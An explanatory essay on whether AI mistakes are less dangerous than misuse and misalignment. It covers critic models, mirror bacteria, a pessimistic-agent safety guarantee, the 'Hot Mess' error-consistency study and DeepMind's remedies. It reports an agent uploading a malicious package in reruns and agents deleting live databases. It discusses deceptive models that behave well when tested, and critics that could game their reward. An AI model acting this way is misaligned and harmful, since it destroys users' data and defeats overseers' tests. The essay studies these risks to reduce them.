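A developer could have a second AI system check every new design solely for ways it could cause harm. This would address Wentworth's point about the question nobody asks, because the developer would have asked it in advance. If instructed to look for military uses in general, the second system would very likely flag the generator, since the link between fusion and bombs is well known.

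William_S suggested training such a critic with a reward of 1 if people who read its critique decided they would be unhappy with the outcome, and 0 otherwise. He noted that the critic could also earn this reward by making harmless plans look frightening. People would then ignore it, as the operators at Three Mile Island had learned to ignore a hot drain pipe. Another AI could argue the other side before human judges, and William_S considered the problem hard but perhaps solvable.

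A critic built from the same model as the designer may share its blind spots. Suppose the designer misses 10 percent of serious dangers. If the critic also misses 10 percent, independently, 1 percent go undetected. If the critic misses half of the dangers the designer missed, 5 percent go undetected. Neither the designer nor the critic could have learned from reading how lithium-7 would behave in the Castle Bravo nuclear test, because nobody had measured it.

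DeepMind's other remedies have similar limits. One AI system for cooling data centres had a shield that kept its actions within a safe operating range. Engineers could specify that range because they knew what overheating does to a computer. Nobody yet knows the safe range for a new compound. Shah and colleagues also recommend deploying systems in stages with rising stakes, as companies have done with self-driving cars. That suits a compound better, since chemists could first make a tiny amount in a sealed container, but it works only if a tiny amount is too little to do the harm.

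### After the plans are public

The inventor's failure to see the danger protects people only briefly. Anyone who wants a bomb will ask whether the invention could be used to make one, which the inventor didn't ask, and may ask the same model. Defenders can ask too, but they cannot delete every copy of the plans.

One reply to *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* calls the story a case of misuse, because somebody has to build the bomb. The commenter proposed keeping the model's weights private and limiting what the public can do with the model. Another commenter thought these limits necessary but insufficient, because a small, well-meaning group with exclusive access could still publish the generator's design without asking whether it could be used to make a bomb. That seems right. The misuse is possible only because of this earlier oversight, which guarding against malicious users would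 not correct.

The scenario also makes the bomb too easy to build. One commenter pointed out that besides a design, a builder needs materials and a great deal of electricity, and governments already watch for unusual power use. John Coster-Mullen, a truck driver, worked out the design of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and built a copy, but another commenter noted that it was not a weapon because it had no uranium core. The sceptic thought pathogens made with gene editing were a more likely route to mass murder, because people can work on them far more secretly.

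### Mirror bacteria

The best real example of an invention whose danger its inventors might not have seen is also from biology. It is the mirror bacterium. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use mostly one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

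In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems depend on molecules that fit together like a hand and a glove. Receptors recognise bacteria by the shapes on their surface, and enzymes cut bacterial proteins into pieces that other cells use to identify what to attack. Receptors may not bind to a mirror-image surface, and enzymes may not cut mirror-image proteins, so an infection could grow without triggering much of the immune response. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria would probably not infect mirror bacteria either, so mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water.

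The same mismatch might also limit the bacteria. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* reports that, according to the UK Government Office for Science, mirror bacteria might struggle to invade host cells or use the nutrients they need. However, some nutrients have no handedness, so the bacteria would not necessarily starve. The only conclusive test would be to make the organism, which is what the scientists want to prevent.

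Nobody has made a mirror organism. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues say in RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might do so in 10 to 30 years. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), early work has begun, and mirror genomes and mirror proteomes (complete sets of proteins) may be key steps.

Institutions responded fairly quickly, but mostly with statements. In February 2025, nearly 100 experts signed an appeal at the Spirit of Asilomar, a biotechnology conference, according to ECOticias. They wrote that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed the same year. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UK Research and Innovation, the British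 government's research funder, only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the magazine he was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium.

Scientists still disagree about how much to restrict research that could lead to mirror bacteria. Mirror-image molecules are useful without the bacteria, and because they resist natural decay, *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) suggests applications that include more stable medicines and long-term information storage. *Mirror Life*, a sceptical blog post, argues that recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells all prompted calls for bans over imagined disasters that never came. This is a good argument against banning all mirror chemistry, but a weaker one for making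 the bacteria, because a single disaster could be irreversible.

### Why people saw this danger in time

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives two reasons why governments have an unusually good chance of preventing mirror life. Mirror bacteria don't exist and are probably at least ten years away, and by most accounts they offer no substantial benefit, so scientists lose little by giving them up. By contrast, when experts raised the alarm about nuclear weapons, countries already had them and gained strategic advantage from them.

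The danger could also be inferred from existing knowledge. Biologists already knew that immune systems depend on the handedness of molecules, so somebody only had to combine that fact with the idea of a mirror cell. The 2024 warning came from people close to the work, including several who had once hoped to create mirror life. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) notes that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

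The warning came in time, but it is too early to say whether it has worked. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agrees mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". Yet 19 months after the warning, Ireland (2026) reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might think.

Shah and colleagues give mirror life as an example of something an AI system doing novel research might have developed without understanding the risk, if people had not warned of it first. Much depends on how fast the research moves. If AI made the relevant biology ten times faster, RAND's estimate of 10 to 30 years would shrink to one to three, about as long as people have been discussing the risk so far.

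AI systems can also produce more inventions than people can easily review. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which AI discovered 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. If 100 specialists each worked 2,000 hours a year and spent one hour on each stable crystal, they would need almost two years to find any rare dangerous ones.

Still, turning a design for a mirror bacterium into an organism would take many difficult laboratory steps, some of which outsiders could notice, and faster reasoning won't necessarily make cells grow faster. AI reviewers could also identify dangers sooner. The case against mirror bacteria mostly combined known facts from different fields, which AI systems may do well. If reviewers use AI as heavily as inventors do, AI-driven research would probably leave enough time to recognize a danger like this one, but almost none for something like the generator,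 which anyone can build as soon as the plans are out.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Every remedy so far needs a person or an AI system to think of the danger. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter looked for one that does not. Their paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids disasters its designers never listed.

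The agent learns to earn rewards. It considers many world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and gives each a probability based on the evidence so far. It takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold called β. It then finds the lowest reward that each plan would earn in any of those models, and chooses the plan whose lowest reward is highest.

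Suppose the agent has two models of the generator:

| World-model | Weight | Reward for publishing | Reward for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design is harmless | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The design makes a bomb | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary agent averages over the models. It expects 0.92 × 0.9, or about 0.83, from publishing and 0.5 from holding back, so it publishes. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.90 also publishes, because the harmless model's weight of 0.92 exceeds the threshold by itself. With β at 0.95, the agent must also include the bomb model. The worst case for publishing is then 0, so the agent holds back.

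An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or if all the agent's plans have a worst case of zero.

### What the guarantee covers

The main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before. The chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

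1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

Here w is the weight the agent gives the true world-model at the start, and c is the weight of a modified copy of that model divided by the weight of the true model. The copy differs only in that all rewards become zero forever once the event happens.

The proof depends on that copy. Until the event happens, the copy predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no evidence can count against it and c never changes. If β is high enough, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or lets the mentor decide. Such a copy exists for every event the agent's models can detect, including events nobody has thought of, so the guarantee could, in principle, cover something like ice-nine.

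Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one toy case, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more often.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models, and working out whether the event has happened must not take more computation than those models allow. People must also trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. For inventions, this last assumption is the weakest, because the mentor may know as little about the danger as the agent does. For example, a mentor who knew only what Castle Bravo's designers knew would have approved the bomb.

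### What the pessimism costs

The general form of the agent requires far too much computation to build, but Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its advantages. Their performance results also hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent may take to match its mentor.

The loss of usefulness is harder to avoid. The theorem covers all unprecedented events, including beneficial ones such as the first cure for a disease. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first use of any new drug or material to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

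They argue informally that a moderately pessimistic agent could still be very useful, because people often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, and an agent that is 99 percent pessimistic could exploit those patterns.

But a β of 0.99 may be too low for the guarantee. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.1. To be 99 percent sure of never causing the event, the agent needs a β of 0.99999. At 0.99 the formula gives a number below zero, which guarantees nothing. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision would raise w, and if w reached 0.9, a β of about 0.9991 would be enough. That is still well above 0.99. The required β would be higher still if c were far smaller than 0.1, as it could be for an event that takes a complicated description, such as a harmless-looking compound that reacts with seawater.

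## An experiment on whether AI errors are consistent or erratic

A pessimistic agent holds back because it may lack important information. But an AI system can also fail when it has all the information it needs. The same model with the same information may succeed at a task nine times and fail the tenth. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of AI models' error varies between attempts and how much is consistent.

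Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal. They predict that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry instead, and the plant melts down.

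### Splitting error into bias and variance

The method gives a model the same question many times and divides its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

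The score ranges from 0, where the model makes the same error every time, to 1, where all of its error comes from differences between attempts. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

Coding gives the simplest example. A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code works. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose a model's code passes one test with probability q. The ideal score is always 1, so:

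- error = 1 − q
- bias² = (1 − q)²
- variance = q(1 − q)
- error-incoherence = q(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q) = q

On a single test, then, the measure simply equals the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

A model that is right nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 90 percent, and one that is wrong nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 10 percent, although their results vary equally. A high score means that when the model fails, it would probably have succeeded on another try, not that the model is unreliable. Across many tests of equal weight, error-incoherence is the chance that a test would be passed on a new attempt after a randomly chosen failure.

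### The models and tasks

The study covers Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers used ten sets of sample questions, one set per prompt, and ran each question three times with each set.

The multiple-choice tests were GPQA, which covers scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, agents had up to an hour to fix each of 500 reported problems in real software. The experiment also included safety questions, such as how a model feels about being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to one safety question on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable.

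### Longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors

On every task, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned more or took more actions, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To test this, the researchers compared the longer half of a model's attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

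This is possible because the measure equals the pass rate only for a single test. Suppose a model takes two tests and passes half the time overall. If it always passes one and always fails the other, all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If it passes each test half the time, its error-incoherence is 50 percent. The longer attempts were apparently closer to the second pattern.

The explanation might still lie in the questions. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain could justify any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model was answering.

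More controlled experiments suggest that task length itself causes some errors. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version in all four experiments, though much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Longer tasks therefore probably cause more errors, but it is less certain that they make errors more erratic, because Zhao did not measure consistency.

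A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is already having difficulty, rather than the cause of that difficulty.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The effect of model size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on the easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise in incoherence with size on the hardest questions.

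Total error fell with model size in every group of questions. Bias fell at about the same rate in each group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error there.

The LessWrong user RobertM thinks the paper emphasises these results selectively. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, he notes that Gemma 3 became less incoherent with size in four of the five groups of questions and only slightly more incoherent in the fifth. One of the researchers replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of their three settings. But those two settings are a toy problem and a survey. In the survey, which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) first reported, one small group of people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent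 were ranked as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about AI errors because it records the opinions of eleven people and does not measure errors.

More seriously, the measure can rise just because a model improves. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran invented answers through the study's own code. A model that answered correctly eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scored 0.125.

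The first score is even higher than the 0.89 that the unit-test formula would give. The reason is that the main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of error instead of squares. In that version, the "average" answer is almost entirely the model's most common answer. If the most common answer is correct, the bias disappears and every slip counts as variance. Over a whole set of questions, the score is then roughly

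answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ answers that are wrong

Suppose a small model makes 50 errors, of which 40 repeat and 10 are erratic, so its error-incoherence is 20 percent. A larger model makes 10 errors, five of each kind, so its error-incoherence is 50 percent. The larger model's error-incoherence is more than twice as high, even though it makes half as many erratic errors.

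Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Graham and colleagues recomputed the results for the hardest fifth of MMLU questions with four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, and did so on GPQA too. Larger models contradict themselves less often, even if a larger share of their remaining errors are erratic. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model would probably care more about how often it fails erratically than about that share.

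This objection is weaker against the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, so a measure that rises with accuracy should have been lower on those questions, but it was higher.

### A toy optimiser

The researchers also trained small models of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters from scratch. The models learned to imitate a simple program that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in steps of fixed length. After training on 20,000 example paths, each model took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points.

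Larger models finished closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This result differs from the others because the models always took the step they rated most likely, so a rerun from the same starting point would give the same path. The variance is therefore across different starting points, not across repeated attempts at one problem.

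RobertM objects that the small models missed the bottom because they lacked ability, not because they had another goal, so their bias is not evidence about misalignment. One of the researchers answered that trends in toy systems have often continued in very large models, and that such measurements predict better than thought experiments. The fall in total error with model size has continued in this way. It is less clear whether the balance between consistent and erratic error will carry over from a 5-million-parameter model that moves down a bowl-shaped surface to an agent that runs a company's servers.

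### Averaging several attempts

Combining several answers reduces erratic error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same.

Averaging nine attempts divides the variance in the earlier table by nine. With a pass rate of 0.9, the variance falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. With a pass rate of 0.1, the variance falls by the same amount, but the total error falls only from 0.90 to 0.82, because nearly all of it is bias.

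Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is often impractical for agents, because many actions are irreversible. Once an agent has deleted a disk, for example, averaging over further attempts can't undo the deletion. But several copies of an agent could vote on a command before one of them runs it, which would stop an erratic deletion if most copies disagreed with it.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

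All the models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on their successors. The closest work is the main experiment by Graham and colleagues, who asked 16 models (including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4) 175 short questions, 20 times each. Another AI model then sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together.

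The models rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. But Graham and colleagues chose questions that were clear and either important or easy to settle, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They did this because a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference about the outcome. A lack of preference might also explain some of Sonnet 4's switching on the question about disconnection. Because the questions were selected this way, the results provide little evidence about long, difficult tasks in which an agent uses tools.

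*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that the overall reliability of AI agents improved only slightly over 24 months of model development, with moderate gains on one benchmark and hardly any on another. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. These findings support the view that more capable models won't automatically be consistent.

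On the other hand, Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of tests in which METR ran agents on the same task several times. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. The 83 percent includes tasks that an agent always gets right, so it doesn't measure repeated failure. But it suggests that whether an agent succeeds depends heavily on something that stays the same between runs, which might be the difficulty of the task, a gap in the agent's skill or a missing fact.

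### What the critics say about the conclusions

RobertM's main complaint is that the paper confuses two meanings of "incoherent". The word ordinarily describes an agent that is muddled and achieves little, but an agent can be highly incoherent in the paper's sense and almost never fail. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the error is so small that the model could pursue a harmful plan very competently. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent under the paper's definition.

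The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They revised the paper and the blog post to use the term "error-incoherence" and to explain that it is separate from how often a model fails. The revised blog post keeps the prediction that future failures may look like industrial accidents, but now calls the results "a piece of evidence" for it instead of "evidence".

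The researchers defended the rest, arguing that if a model's errors are nearly all variance, any unwanted goal it pursues is unlikely to be the same from one copy or one day to the next, which is better. Their argument seems right for models whose training rewards what people really want. They added that a badly chosen training objective could produce consistent harm, but said they don't believe their own tasks had this problem to any meaningful degree.

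That last point limits the study more than the wording does. A science quiz or a coding exercise gives a model little reason to pursue a different goal, so the tasks were unlikely to reveal much misalignment of the kind people fear. RobertM also objects that the paper leaves out deceptive models. One of the researchers replied that a deceptive model's errors would count as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But if the model behaved well whenever it thought someone was testing it, the experiment would measure no error, and so no bias.

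Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raises a problem that is closer to ignorance. A system may give consistent answers that gradually stop matching reality, pass every routine check, and mislead the people who rely on it. The experiment's method needs a known correct answer, so it can't detect this drift where nobody has one. Kinne has an interest in the problem, having founded a company that offers a way to detect it, but the problem is real. For example, the database that still listed the school in Minab as a military target was consistent for years but out of date.

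### A missing fact is missing on every attempt

Missing information mostly adds to the bias term in the formula. If nobody connects an agent to the maintenance log, the agent lacks that information on every attempt. If it also reasons the same way each time, it will tend to overload the same power line. The method would then count this error as bias, as it would the errors of an agent with a wrong goal.

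The industrial accidents described earlier mostly fit this pattern, which the study calls bias, better than they fit the story about French poetry. Castle Bravo's designers would have predicted about 6 megatons however often they repeated the calculation. The operators at Three Mile Island were paying attention, but they held to one false picture of the reactor, and the crew at Davis-Besse had already made the same mistake.

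Ignorance can also produce erratic errors. Suppose an agent has to delete one of two disks, and their names don't show which holds the live data. If it picks at random, it is right half the time and its error-incoherence is 50 percent, even though the only problem is a missing label. Its errors can also be erratic if it could look the disk up but does so on only some attempts.

Misalignment can also be erratic. Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package in about 45 percent of Anthropic's reruns. Scoring each upload as a failure gives a pass rate of 0.55, so the behaviour would count as 55 percent incoherent, although Anthropic calls it misalignment.

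| Cause of the failure | What happens on repeated attempts | How the method counts it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a fact and cannot find it | Usually the same error | Mostly bias | Supplying the fact |
| The agent lacks a fact and guesses | The error comes and goes | Partly variance | Supplying the fact |
| The agent could look up the fact but doesn't always do so | The error comes and goes | Partly variance | Requiring a check |
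| The agent loses track of something it was told | The error comes and goes | Partly variance | Repeating the fact, or a vote |
| The agent has a wrong goal | Often the same error | Mostly bias | Changing its training |

One response to the study proposes a way to separate some of these causes. Researchers would first rerun the cases in which a model failed, repeating the important information just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the model had lost track of that information. If the failure persists, they would give the model a tool or a prompt for requesting more information. If the model uses it and then avoids the harm, it had failed to look for what it needed. Any remaining failures are more likely to come from a problem with the model's values. The response predicts that losing track of information will explain most of the erratic errors, because this should get worse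 as tasks get longer, but that is still a guess.

These tests would not cover the grid agent, which may not know there is anything to ask about. That case needs reruns with and without the missing fact, like those Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If the agent overloads the line in every run without the fact and in none with it, its ignorance caused the failure, even though that failure would count as bias in the original study. The study alone can't show whether mistakes are a smaller danger than misalignment, because its bias term includes errors from both ignorance and misalignment.

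The difference also affects how developers should test an agent. If it fails erratically on 1 percent of attempts, 30 runs have about a 26 percent chance of catching the failure, and it takes roughly 300 runs to be 95 percent sure of seeing it at least once. More runs won't reveal an error caused by a missing fact unless the test contains the same gap as the real job. If the disk labelled "staging" in a company's test does hold only test data, the agent can delete it in every run without revealing the mistake that destroyed PocketOS's database.

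## Whether mistakes are a smaller danger than misuse and misalignment

The hot mess experiment left open whether ignorance or a wrong goal is the more dangerous cause of error. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind answer that question by argument. They find it "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm", judge such harm significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper. Their case has four premises:

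1. A mistake has no adversary behind it.
2. Safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and it should work about as well on AI mistakes.
3. Where people already defend against attackers, the same defences stop errors.
4. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so more capable systems will make fewer of them.

They allow two exceptions. An AI system doing original research might develop a harmful technology without realising it, as in Wentworth's story of the fusion generator. And armed forces might deploy AI where the stakes are extreme because they fear falling behind a rival.

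### A mistake has nobody behind it

The best reason to think that mistakes are less dangerous than misuse and misalignment is that a hacker or a misaligned system can study the checks on an agent's actions and keep trying until something passes. Suppose an action has to pass three checks, each of which catches 90 percent of harmful actions. If the checks fail independently, one in 1,000 mistakes gets past all three. A hacker or a misaligned system can get harmful actions through much more often.

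But if all three checks are copies of one model, they may share its blind spots, and the rate could be as high as one in ten.

Shared blind spots matter even more when many copies of one model do the work. Suppose 1,000 power companies each employ a human dispatcher who has a 1 percent chance of making a serious error on any given day, independently of the others. About ten dispatchers will err each day, and practically never as many as 30. Now suppose the companies replace them with copies of one model, and on one day in 100 the weather exposes a blind spot that every copy shares. The average is still ten errors a day, but all 1,000 copies err on the same day. A country can cope with blackouts in ten districts far more easily than in all of them at once.

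There is good evidence that copies of a model repeat the same error, but little evidence that they fail together. OpenAI traced several of the GPT-5.6 Sol deletions, which happened on separate computers, to the same confusion about the home directory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that agents with the same underlying model may fail together, but says that evidence from deployed systems is limited.

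*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a flaw in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than most people. Amateurs who knew about the flaw could beat the program consistently. Every copy of that version presumably had the same flaw, which supports the objection. But people found the flaw by deliberately attacking the program, and opponents who did not know about it kept losing. Both facts support DeepMind's point about adversaries.

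### How much the safety record proves

Shah and colleagues concede that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because "severe harm" is such a high bar. The record is also short. Suppose no human mistake has reached that bar in the 81 years since 1945. Even if the true risk were 3.6 percent a year, a clean record that long would occur about one time in 20, and a risk of that size would make a disaster almost certain within a century. Engineers also lack the kind of understanding of neural networks that they have of how a reactor behaves.

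Luck has also prevented some disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how American warships dropped small depth charges in October 1962 to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew didn't know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. On any other submarine there, their agreement would have been enough, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. This is a military case, so it falls under one of DeepMind's exceptions, but it is a reason not to credit safety engineering with every disaster that didn't happen.

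Civilian industries have a better claim to having earned their safety record, though engineers did not earn it alone. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) stress the role of courts, insurers and outside inspectors in nuclear power and aviation. They cite a 1932 American case that faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although few tugs had one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without one, which is essentially the rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile, enforced here by a judge.

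Formal procedures don't always have this effect. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that people followed the rules while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of facts they did not want to face. Risk management at AI companies is still largely voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the outside pressure that made other industries careful is mostly missing.

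The strongest objection to this premise is that AI agents can act too quickly for people to catch their mistakes. Many safeguards against human error give a second person time to notice, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database before anyone could have stopped it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails. The evidence for this objection is solid, but it comes only from small accidents, many of which people could repair.

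Rapid AI progress could also make it harder to learn from accidents. Safety engineers improve a design by investigating its failures and changing the next version. Yet Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will accelerate AI research so much that people have very little time to notice problems and react. Investigators might then finish explaining one model's accident after its successor had replaced it. The DeepMind paper plans for this acceleration when it discusses misalignment, but its short discussion of mistakes relies on ordinary safety practice without addressing whether that practice could keep up.

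### Defences against attackers

Some defences work whatever the cause of the harm. If an account doesn't have permission to delete a live database, neither a thief nor a confused agent can use it to do so. Other defences only check who is acting. The PocketOS agent held a valid token, so Railway's system carried out its command as if the owner had sent it.

Preparing for an enemy can cause accidents. The Soviet satellites that falsely reported five missiles in 1983 and the Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 were both there to guard against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that accidentally released anthrax spores in April 1979, killing at least 66 people, which they blame on a procedural failure and poor maintenance. DeepMind's premise therefore seems right about measures that limit damage, but much less reliable for defences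 in general.

Defences also cost money and slow people down, so competition may weaken them. Shah and colleagues condition their conclusion on people continuing to apply normal precautions to AI, and they warn in the same paper of a race to the bottom on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly expects companies to feel pressure to give up safeguards, such as narrow permissions, that are expensive or slow to develop.

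The evidence for this objection is mostly expert judgement. One of the few documented decisions is Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one with extra training on impossible tasks, and there is no evidence that a competitor prompted it. Carelessness also does not require competition. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the space race had largely ended by the time of the Challenger disaster in 1986, and that Chernobyl was a state project without international rivals.

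### Capable systems get bigger jobs

The evidence for DeepMind's fourth premise is fairly good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems generally became more reliable during 2025 and fabricated information less often, but that companies deployed them far more widely as a result. If the failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was and people use the systems 20 times as much, the number of failures doubles.

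Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The total also leaves out how much harm each failure does, which depends on the jobs people give the system. The same report concludes that no combination of methods yet makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. Better models may change that, but each improvement will also lead somebody to try a task where more is at stake.

### DeepMind's four remedies

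Shah and colleagues propose four ways to reduce mistakes: make AI systems more capable, keep them out of situations with extreme stakes, put shields around their actions and deploy them in stages.

They think a ban on extreme-stakes uses would be practical because few settings exist where a handful of innocent errors could cause severe harm. They cite the American and Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons. But a ban is least likely to hold where they consider mistakes most dangerous, because armed forces that deploy risky systems under pressure from a rival have the same reason to ignore it. A ban also requires people to recognise the stakes in advance, and a model that designs new compounds may look like any other research software.

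Their example of a shield comes from Google's data centres, which use a great deal of energy to keep their servers cool. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain how it works:

1. Every five minutes, an AI system in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how possible settings would affect energy use.
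3. The system discards actions it has little confidence in, then picks the most efficient one that satisfies a list of safety limits written by the operators.
4. The control system at the data centre checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the AI system still breaks a limit, the controls automatically return to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the system off at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

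The check in the last step is the shield, and it can catch a mistake the AI system cannot notice, because the local controls have their own list of limits. The design also depends on having a neutral state to return to. A cooling plant can go back to its old rules, but a deleted database cannot be restored unless somebody kept a backup.

Gamble and Gao say they also gave up some energy savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. It still cut the energy needed for cooling by about 30 percent.

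The same project is an example of staged release. In 2016 the AI system only made recommendations, and operators decided whether to follow them. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly within narrow limits, which Google planned to widen as the technology matured. Each stage gave operators a chance to find faults before the system had enough control to do greater damage.

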